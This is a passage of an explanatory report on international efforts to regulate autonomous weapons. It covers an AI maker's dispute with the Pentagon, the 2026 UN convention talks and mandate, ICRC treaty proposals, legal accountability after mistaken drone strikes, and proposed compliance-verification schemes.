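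A claim about reliability should be open to testing. Amodei's public statement gave no error rates, and the Pentagon tests models itself, so it may have evidence the maker lacks. A permanent ban would also outlast its justification if the models improved. A contract could instead forbid using a model in weapons that select and engage targets until the whole system passed tests both sides had agreed on. That would give the government a way to lift the restriction and the company a reason to help it do so.

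Testing could not settle the surveillance dispute in the same way, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is a moral judgement about its customer's conduct, and its best argument is the ordinary freedom not to take part. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. On that view, Anthropic was entitled to refuse and the Pentagon was entitled to use another supplier. The two sides are still fighting in court over whether the government may also punish Anthropic for refusing.

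## Negotiations on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" relies on the law to set limits, and most governments want to change the law on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. They agreed to draft an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

### How the convention makes rules

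States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework treaty. Most of its rules are in separate protocols, and a state joins by accepting the convention and at least two of them. The five existing protocols cover weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the clearing of unexploded munitions after a war. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would probably become the sixth protocol.

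A new protocol binds only the states that accept it, and enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. Russia could therefore let other states adopt a protocol and not join it itself. Russia still has reasons to prevent one, because a protocol can affect states that never join. Their allies may refuse to buy or help operate the weapons it forbids, and critics can cite it whenever those weapons kill civilians.

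The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal by formally objecting. Many other UN bodies can settle a dispute by voting. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement", according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

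One advantage of consensus is that the main military powers at least do not object to any rule the CCW adopts. But it has produced little recently. The parties last restricted the use of a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because it banned a weapon before armies had used it widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the ICRC then held several expert meetings. The United States at first opposed a ban while it developed lasers that could damage eyes as well as sensors. It changed its policy in September 1995, and the CCW's first review conference adopted the protocol the next month. A Chinese company had offered a portable blinding laser for sale that year. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

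The protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure someone's eyes. This narrow definition made the ban acceptable to states that relied on other lasers. A ban on machines that select people as targets could gain acceptance in the same way, because it would still allow missile defences.

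The precedent is weaker in other respects. Blinding lasers offered armies little they could not achieve in other ways, but navies have relied on automatic guns since 1980, and both sides in the war in Ukraine want more autonomy in their weapons. A test based on design is also harder to apply to software, because an update can turn a piloted weapon into one that searches for targets. The GGE considered defining autonomous weapons by their purpose and rejected the idea. Before the group adopted its report in September 2026, the chair said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", according to the United Nations transcript.

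### From informal talks to an agreed text

The CCW's parties first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the GGE at their fifth review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principles, states should also consider the risks that hackers could take over a weapon or terrorists could acquire it. The principles are not binding and do not require a person to approve each attack. Their main achievement was to establish common ground on responsibility for later drafts to build on.

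The parties could not agree at the 2021 review conference to start treaty negotiations, so the talks continued. In 2023 they gave the GGE the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text while postponing their main disagreement.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024. Delegates debated it section by section, and the chair revised the wording as they went. During the September 2025 session, for example, delegates discussed a new version of the first section on Thursday and further wording from the ICRC on Friday (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, along with many informal consultations. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties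 to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The text had support as a starting point, but any paragraph that even one delegation disliked was at risk of deletion, and the pressure to delete grew as the deadline approached. At the March 2026 session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

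### Who obtained the late deletions

On the afternoon of 4 September, the chair asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its official end. They finished the report that evening behind closed doors. *The Washington Post* later reported that American and Russian diplomats had worked through the document for about 15 hours and removed several safeguards. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises the *Post*'s account, which relies on three sources and on documents the newspaper saw. The deletions included:

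- a requirement that the weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a clause requiring users to take ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike

Each of the two countries sent about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Neither government responded to the newspaper's questions.

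Austria complained publicly at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were missing. The complaint is consistent with the *Post*'s account, but because Austria did not name the delegations, it does not confirm which country asked for each change.

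Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the *Post* that the changes could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. That is possible, but the chair said that the adopted text still requires control and human judgment, and the law of war obliges attackers to verify their targets regardless of the report. The removal of "predictable" and "reliable" may matter more. According to the chair, the text instead requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle one time in ten could meet that requirement if its commander understands the error rate.

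Governments that wanted stronger rules joined the consensus on the report on 4 September because the alternative was no agreed text. Austria called the result a "solid basis" for negotiations. Türkiye also joined the consensus but rejected that use of the report. It stated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that wherever the text uses "must", it restates duties that each state already has.

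### What states wanted from the Review Conference

The seventh review conference opened on 16 November. Several proposals for the next stage were already circulating.

| Proposed by | Length of the process | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | A binding protocol |
| Peru | Two years | A binding protocol |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding text |
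| Russia | No deadline | Further discussion in the GGE |

On 22 October, fifty states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. They suggested three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual CCW meeting, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The schedule was ambitious, as the same body had just spent 30 days over three years on a non-binding text.

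Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for new protocols, and Peru's two-year plan was the more realistic basis for a compromise. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The campaign counts more supporters worldwide, 130, partly because many governments are not parties to the CCW.

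Britain, France and Germany were between the main camps. France and Germany signed the October call and have for years favoured a two-level approach, which would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate the others. Britain did not sign. It told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a new mandate that built on the September report and could "command broad support", which in practice meant one that Washington could accept. China also avoided taking a side, calling in September for a "mutually acceptable" mandate and supporting the continued development of rules within the CCW.

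### The dispute over who could speak

Russia delayed the conference before delegates discussed any of these proposals. Observers such as the European Union, the ICRC and campaign groups have long been able to speak at CCW meetings. The EU, an observer since 1995, had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas because Russia would not agree to them. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and wanted the whole observer segment to stop if any state complained that an observer had broken this condition. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States, the other main opponent of a binding mandate, also objected to Russia's terms.

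Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) that the dispute resumed when the review conference opened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and some of the later work took place in closed meetings. Russia had little to lose by arguing about procedure, because the conference was due to end on Friday and every lost hour left treaty supporters less time to win over reluctant governments.

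### How the mandate became weaker

Løvold, who followed the conference for Lex International, describes how the wording changed over the last two days. The account is detailed but relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same words in square brackets, which mark disagreement, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
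| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; later the presumption disappeared |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 a.m. | Elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

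By 2 a.m. the majority had given up the promise of a binding result, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the final version just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to another *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

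Russia forced the last concessions, but the United States also opposed a mandate for a binding treaty and preferred voluntary norms. The 2 a.m. text would have left the legal status open even if Russia had accepted it.

### What the mandate requires

The adopted mandate gives the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on LAWS by consensus. The group's first sessions will be in March and August 2027. It will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

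| | 2023 mandate | 2026 mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Consider and formulate elements of an instrument | Elaborate an instrument |
| Legal status | Not prejudged | Still open |
| Decisions | By consensus | By consensus |
| Period | 2024 to 2026 | 2027 and 2028 |

The new task is a small step forward, because the GGE must now produce an instrument, when before it only had to produce material for one. The verb Russia insisted on, "elaborate", does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, under a resolution that Russia had sponsored, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. Unlike the mandate for autonomous weapons, however, that mandate specified a convention.

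Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road".

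Leaving the legal status until the end may also weaken the text. A government that does not know whether a provision will be binding has good reason to negotiate as if it will be. The United States might accept a strict limit on how long a weapon may search if the limit were only a recommendation, but resist the same limit while a treaty remained possible. Supporters of a treaty risk making concessions for two years to obtain a binding protocol and then receiving a weak declaration. An early decision on status would let both sides negotiate content with less guesswork, but the conference could not reach consensus on status.

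### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states adopt a treaty with two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects, and those designed or used to target people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting:

- targets, to objects that are military by nature
- the area, duration and scale of each use
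- the situations of use, to places without civilians or civilian objects
- the relationship between people and the weapon, so that someone supervises it and can intervene or deactivate it in time

Under this proposal, a ship could keep a gun that shoots down missiles. A munition that hunts rocket launchers could remain legal if the army confined it to an area without civilians and could still call it off. The treaty would ban the same munition if its network kept learning during the search. It would also ban a quadcopter that attacked anyone it found in a trench, even if no civilian lived within 20 kilometres.

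The ban on targeting people has a practical basis as well as a moral one. A soldier can become protected at any moment by surrendering, perhaps with a gesture that a sensor cannot interpret, whereas a tank usually remains a lawful target. But the distinction between people and objects is imperfect, because a munition that destroys a tank also kills its crew, who may want to surrender too. The ICRC accepts that risk in attacks on objects so that the rule against targeting people can be clear.

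States that oppose the ban can point to places where everyone present is a fighter, such as a fenced and mined strip between two armies. A machine that shot intruders there might comply with the law. But the exception would be hard to limit, because armies would have to decide which other areas had no civilians, and a deserter or a lost farmer could enter any of them.

On 18 November, halfway through the review conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Three days later it expressed regret that they had not agreed to a clear negotiating mandate. The September text already contains versions of some restrictions the ICRC proposed, including limits on area and duration, but it is much further from the bans the ICRC proposed. Stop Killer Robots complains that the new mandate will delay any prohibition on weapons that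 target people.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia, the United States, Israel, Türkiye and some others doubt that new binding rules are needed, partly because the law of war applies to every weapon. An army that launches an indiscriminate attack breaks the law whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. Russia and the United States would therefore leave controls largely to individual governments, in line with that law.

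Another reason is that the technology is changing fast, so a treaty written around today's weapons might forbid a future one that distinguishes civilians from combatants better than soldiers can. Even the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which favours further action, recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. Governments also have a security interest. Russia argued in a 2024 working paper that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. A state that honoured a ban could be at a disadvantage against one that secretly broke it, and checking software for compliance is difficult.

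Supporters of new law accept that the existing rules apply, but object that governments disagree about what those rules require, so the same weapon could pass a legal review in one country and fail in another. Courts are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon.

The history of blinding lasers supports them. The law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but in 1988 a US Army legal memorandum concluded that using lasers to blind soldiers would be lawful. The 1995 protocol settled the question. If governments had waited to agree on how to read the general rule, some might have continued to consider the weapon legal until armies depended on it.

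New law would help only if it were more precise than existing law. A binding protocol that required "appropriate" control would let each government decide what was appropriate, much as the Pentagon's directive lets its own officials decide. A non-binding text that set a maximum search time could change more in practice if armies followed it. Supporters therefore need specific limits as much as binding force. They lost ground on specific limits in September, then failed to secure binding force in November.

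Changing technology is a stronger argument against detailed technical standards, which states could put in an annex and revise, than against a ban on machines selecting people as targets. Such a ban does not depend on how well the machines perform.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Every UN member can vote in the General Assembly, and no country has a veto there. Austria and other states have used the Assembly to show that concern about autonomous weapons is widespread.

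| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second arranged two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. The third called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, which suggests its position hardened in 2025.

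These majorities suggest that few governments are willing to oppose the process openly. They do not show that more than 160 countries want a ban, because the resolutions asked for little and a government could vote for all of them while preferring a voluntary code. The third UN General Assembly resolution, for example, welcomes the GGE's work and reaffirms that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which nobody disputes.

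General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, but a majority can use the Assembly to open treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### A treaty made outside the CCW

Before the conference began, Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, doubted that Russia and the United States would accept any legal restrictions in the CCW, according to Løvold. Herlofson wanted Norway and others to start preparing separate talks. Two earlier treaties were negotiated this way. In October 1996, after the CCW had tightened its rules on mines without banning them, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, and states adopted a treaty 15 months later.

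Both processes were fast and produced stronger treaties than the CCW could have adopted, because the participants already wanted a ban and no single state could block the text. The treaties ban whole categories of weapon, including their production and stockpiling, and require states to destroy their stocks. For autonomous weapons, a group of willing states could restore the text deleted in September and ban machines from targeting people.

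The drawback is that the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. They would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too, and a treaty among countries that do not make such weapons would have little direct effect. The mine treaty suggests that it could still have some influence on countries that do not join. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, and for years its policies were close to the treaty's terms. But in 2024 it approved sending such mines to Ukraine. A treaty seems to influence countries outside it most when they do not badly need the weapon.

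Armies want autonomous weapons more than most of them wanted anti-personnel mines in 1997, when the treaty banning those mines was signed, and there is no record of thousands of civilian victims to cause the same public revulsion. A treaty could still restrict sales of components from member states, discourage banks from investing, and make it harder for American forces to use certain weapons alongside European allies. These effects would depend on which countries joined. Germany and South Korea, which have large arms industries, would matter more than a dozen states that don't buy autonomous weapons.

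Another route is through the CCW itself, where Article 8 lets a majority of the parties require a conference on a new protocol, open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots points out. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August 2026. If all 66 signed a formal request, they could obtain a conference that Russia could not block. The conference might not produce a treaty, however. The convention requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto.

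The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty shows how states could get around a veto. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus, so its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. States that want rules on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the GGE produces a good draft and one or two governments reject it. This possibility might make the GGE's draft stronger, because a government has less reason to veto a text if it expects to lose the vote afterwards. But opponents could respond by weakening the draft early, as they did in September, so that there is little worth taking to the General Assembly.

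## Responsibility after unlawful attacks and checks on compliance

Suppose an army launches an autonomous drone to search farmland for military lorries. The drone finds an ambulance marked with a red cross, mistakes it for a military lorry and destroys it, killing three people. The law of war protects medical vehicles, but nobody intended this. Under present law there is a good chance that no court would convict anyone, and the victims' families might receive nothing.

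### Who could face a war crimes charge

To secure a conviction, a prosecutor must connect the accused to the attack through intent, knowledge or recklessness, because causing a death is not enough (Justice in Conflict, *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, 2025). The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

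The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, where a person is willing to let a result happen but isn't certain that it will. The difference between recklessness and knowledge matters for weapons with known error rates. An operator who launches a drone knowing that it has a one in three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is arguably reckless, but does not know that it will hit one.

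The operator is the easiest person to connect to the attack on the ambulance. An operator who sent the drone to hunt ambulances would be guilty of a war crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) also treats the reckless use in a city of a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones as an easy case. But this operator followed the manual and expected the drone to find lorries. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at medical vehicles, and the operator had no such intention. Forgetting to check for a nearby field hospital would be negligent, which is usually a matter for military discipline or national law.

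A commander who ordered the launch must have had the same intent or knowledge, and test results could help prove it. The munition in the earlier example, with a 1% error rate, had about an 87% chance of wrongly attacking a vehicle in a town. A commander who had read that figure and chose the town anyway could hardly claim not to have expected a mistake. But a defence lawyer could argue that expecting a mistake is different from directing an attack at civilians.

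The official who approved the drone did not choose any target. Under the Rome Statute, people who only assist a crime are liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An official who ignored tests in which the drone attacked ambulances might be reckless, but almost certainly did not want ambulances destroyed. Crootof reports that the law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility" to cover such cases. Officials would answer for objectively foreseeable failures of the weapons review. The proposal has some appeal, because these officials have months to consider evidence that operators never see.

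A programmer who deliberately made the software attack ambulances could be guilty of a war crime. More often, one team chooses the training images, another writes the code and a third supplies the camera, and nobody understands the whole system well enough to foresee that it will attack an ambulance by mistake. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, and the programmer may have finished work years before the war began. International tribunals generally try only human beings, and a drone has no intentions for a prosecutor to prove.

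Lawyers disagree about how serious this accountability gap is, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) reviews the literature to find out why. The gap also exists for human decisions, since a pilot who bombs an ambulance after an honest mistake usually commits no war crime. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes that mistakes in war inevitably leave such gaps, whether or not AI causes them. Autonomy makes the problem worse in one respect, because investigators can ask a pilot what went wrong, but even a neural network's designers may be unable to reconstruct why it selected the ambulance as a target.

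Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Control would help to identify who was in charge, but Crootof points out that it would not supply the missing mental element of a crime, because a well-informed operator with a well-tested weapon can still launch an attack that goes wrong. Sparrow's moral argument concerns whom it would be fair to blame, and after a real accident it may be right that nobody is criminally liable.

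### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for a crime committed by forces under their effective control if they knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or report it to the authorities. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly, for the reasons shown in the table, even though it punishes a failure to supervise.

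| Element | A soldier deliberately shoots at an ambulance | A drone attacks an ambulance by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A crime by a subordinate | The soldier has committed one | The drone cannot commit one, because it has no intent |
| Effective control | The commander can give orders and impose discipline | The commander can set limits and perhaps recall the drone, but cannot discipline it |
| Knowledge | Reports of earlier abuses give warning | It is unclear what counts as a warning |
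| Failure to act | The commander did not stop or report the soldier | The commander could have grounded the drone, but has no offender to report |

The biggest obstacle is that Article 28 holds a commander responsible for someone else's crime, and in this case no one else has committed one. The article would still apply if a human operator deliberately sent drones to attack ambulances and the commander ignored reports of the attacks.

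The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander had reason to know of a crime only if the commander had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry." The "should have known" standard in Article 28 appears to be stricter on commanders. In a passage that Crootof quotes, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic asked whether one robot's unlawful act would give notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. It seems right to treat the act as notice about every robot whose software is identical.

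The law may therefore treat later attacks differently from the first. If the army learns that its drones confuse ambulances with lorries and keeps launching them unchanged, its commanders can no longer claim that they did not foresee the danger. A court that accepts recklessness as a basis for liability might then hold them directly liable, without treating the drone as a subordinate.

Some lawyers would rewrite the doctrine of command responsibility so that a weapon can take the subordinate's place. Crootof objects that this would turn negligence into a war crime. There are a few precedents for treating it as one. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. But fatal accidents are common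 in war, and Crootof fears that if negligence were enough, every commander would be a war criminal and the label would lose its force. That is a good reason not to expand international crimes, but a weaker one against punishing negligence under national law. American military law, for example, already punishes negligence that causes a death.

### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible for the harm to the ambulance even if no individual is guilty. The GGE's 2022 report affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that may involve autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*. The army's use of the drone counts as the state's own conduct. If that use broke international law, the state owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation or formally acknowledging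 the wrong.

Responsibility still requires a breach. If the army tested the drone properly, took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, its lawyers can argue that the attack was a lawful accident, and the family is then probably owed nothing. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, reach the same conclusion about many of the civilians whom states kill in war.

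Crootof's remedy is to recognise "war torts" alongside war crimes. A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing a road accident, for which the injured person can claim compensation. In the 2016 version of the proposal, a war tort is a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a state must pay. For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposes strict liability, so victims would not have to prove anybody was careless. The state could defend itself by showing that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

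Strict liability would also give armies a reason to use these weapons less often. In the earlier worked example, a wide search caused an average of 0.4 wrongful attacks per mission and a narrow one 0.04. If the state paid $1 million in compensation for each wrongful attack, the wide search would add $400,000 to the expected cost of a mission and the narrow one $40,000. Under a negligence rule, an army that planned every mission carefully would pay nothing, however many missions it flew.

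A later article with the same short title, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), goes further and proposes that states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians as well as unlawful ones. This would help the ambulance crew's families most, because their compensation would not depend on whether the mistake was reasonable. Governments would find it much harder to accept, since it would cover the ordinary civilian harm that the proportionality rule allows.

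There is some evidence that governments will pay if they do not have to admit guilt. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but it never admitted fault. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, according to a press report that Crootof cites. But these payments were voluntary or part of a settlement, so they do not show that a government would accept a standing duty to pay.

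Limited jurisdiction is one obstacle to accountability. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and in 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted its jurisdiction in general. The United States, Russia, China and France did not. Special commissions can award compensation after a particular war, but Crootof (2023) notes in *Implementing War Torts* that they have limited jurisdiction and mainly help politically popular groups of victims. The International Criminal Court has a similar problem with criminal cases because the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members, though it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

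State immunity also generally prevents one country's courts from hearing claims over what another country's armed forces did in a war. The International Court of Justice upheld this rule in 2012, even for Nazi atrocities. A treaty could require its parties to waive immunity for war torts. Crootof also suggests a specialised tribunal, which states might accept more readily because it could hear only one kind of claim.

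Secrecy would remain a problem under any of these arrangements. Strict liability would spare the families from having to find the fault in the software, but they would still have to show whose drone it was, and perhaps that it was autonomous. Even in well-studied cases, accounts can differ in ways that greatly affect who is blamed. Crootof writes that the computer on the Vincennes labelled the airliner as a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that the computer identified the plane correctly and the crew rejected the identification.

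### What the UN text asks armies to investigate

Under the accountability section of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, and to take appropriate action. They must also ensure that individuals are accountable, partly by keeping these weapons within a human chain of command. To make this easier, states "should" give operators understandable displays, clear instructions and training in what the weapon can and cannot do.

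The words "may involve" are useful because an army would have to investigate the destroyed ambulance before anyone had shown that the attack was unlawful. But the mechanisms are internal, so the army would investigate itself. The draft did not require it to publish the findings, meet a deadline, use investigators from outside the chain of command or inform the families.

It also did not specify what data to keep. For the ambulance, investigators would need at least the search settings, the software version, the target profile and the images the drone recorded before it dived. The drone's memory is destroyed when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the images first, and jamming might prevent that. The settings and software version are easier to preserve because the army can store them before launch.

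The July 2026 draft's demand for traceable and explainable weapons would have helped investigators. In a United Nations transcript, the chair's summary of the adopted report mentions measures on responsibility and accountability but not traceability. In another, Türkiye states for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. An army that wants its own investigators to see the manufacturer's code should therefore secure that right in the purchase contract.

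### Sealed records of each attack

Investigations begin with a known incident, but parties to a treaty would also want to know whether others were complying when no incident had come to light. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun, but a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may be physically identical. Letting inspectors read the software would reveal military secrets, and the army could install a different version minutes after they left. An American commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable".

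The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way around this. Instead of proving that a weapon cannot attack by itself, an army would prove afterwards that a person had controlled each attack. The scheme in Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, works roughly as follows:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
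2. A tamper-proof device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, computes a digital fingerprint of the record and adds the time.
3. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and stores the fingerprint it receives from the control station.
4. Inspectors from an international body collect the fingerprints during regular visits. The records themselves stay with the army.
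5. Months later, the inspectors choose an attack, ask for its record, compute the fingerprint again and compare the two.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the whole record. Changing a single bit of the record produces a different code. A typical modern hash has 256 bits, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so it is practically impossible to invent a second record that matches. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code, so the inspectors can hold the fingerprints of every attack in a war without learning anything about tactics.

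A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the glass box sealed it. The two time stamps would show that a command came before the weapon fired, and the stored fingerprint would show that the weapon was in contact with that control station. The video could also show how long the operator looked at the target. If an army approved hundreds of attacks after a few seconds each, inspectors could see the pattern, which outsiders cannot see in the use of Lavender.

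Inspectors could check a sample of records instead of every one. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests choosing some at random and others because of suspicious signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or more groups of drones than the available operators could control. Suppose 100 of an army's 10,000 logged attacks have no valid record. A random check of 300 attacks would find at least one of these about 95% of the time.

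That calculation covers only attacks that appear in the log. An army could keep unregistered weapons without glass boxes, and inspectors would learn of them only from wreckage, witnesses or intelligence. It could also claim that enemy fire had destroyed records it wanted to hide. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a powerful autonomous weapon would need large test programmes, which are hard to hide. This is less reassuring now that small companies can add autonomous functions to cheap drones.

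An army could also satisfy the scheme without exercising real control. A matching hash proves only that a record has not changed since it was sealed, so data that was false before sealing would still pass the check. More simply, the army could pay someone to press a button whenever the software proposed a target. Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this by requiring commanders to judge each target without relying on a machine's assessment, but that would also forbid much of the targeting software that armies now use.

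Jamming can instead make an honest army look guilty. If a pilot selects a tank and then loses the link while the drone flies the last 500 metres by itself, the drone might never receive the fingerprint, even though a person chose the target. Altmann proposes that weapons destroyed in their own attack send their data to the control station beforehand, but this also requires a working link. He acknowledges that ways of cheating still need systematic study. He expects the extra cost to be negligible and considers political will the main problem.

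The scheme also fits a different rule from the one under discussion in Geneva. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a person to decide on every attack, with narrow exceptions for defences such as Phalanx. The GGE's text allows a weapon to select targets within limits that people have set. Before launch, an army could seal a mission file containing those limits, including the area, duration and target types, along with the software version. Inspectors could later compare the file with the place and time of a strike. This would be simpler than filming operators and would work under jamming, but it would not show whether the commander had good reasons for those limits.

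### Chemical weapons and landmines

Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. Armies had little need for either weapon, so these cases are weak evidence about autonomous drones. The treaties on chemical weapons and landmines are more instructive because they cover weapons that armies had stockpiled and used.

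| | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can examine | Stockpiles, factories and chemical traces | Stockpiles, minefields and injuries | Drones and wreckage, but seldom the software |
| Main checks | Declarations and international inspections | Annual reports and monitoring by campaigners | None agreed |
| Main failure so far | Secret stocks and use | Open withdrawal | No binding rule to break |

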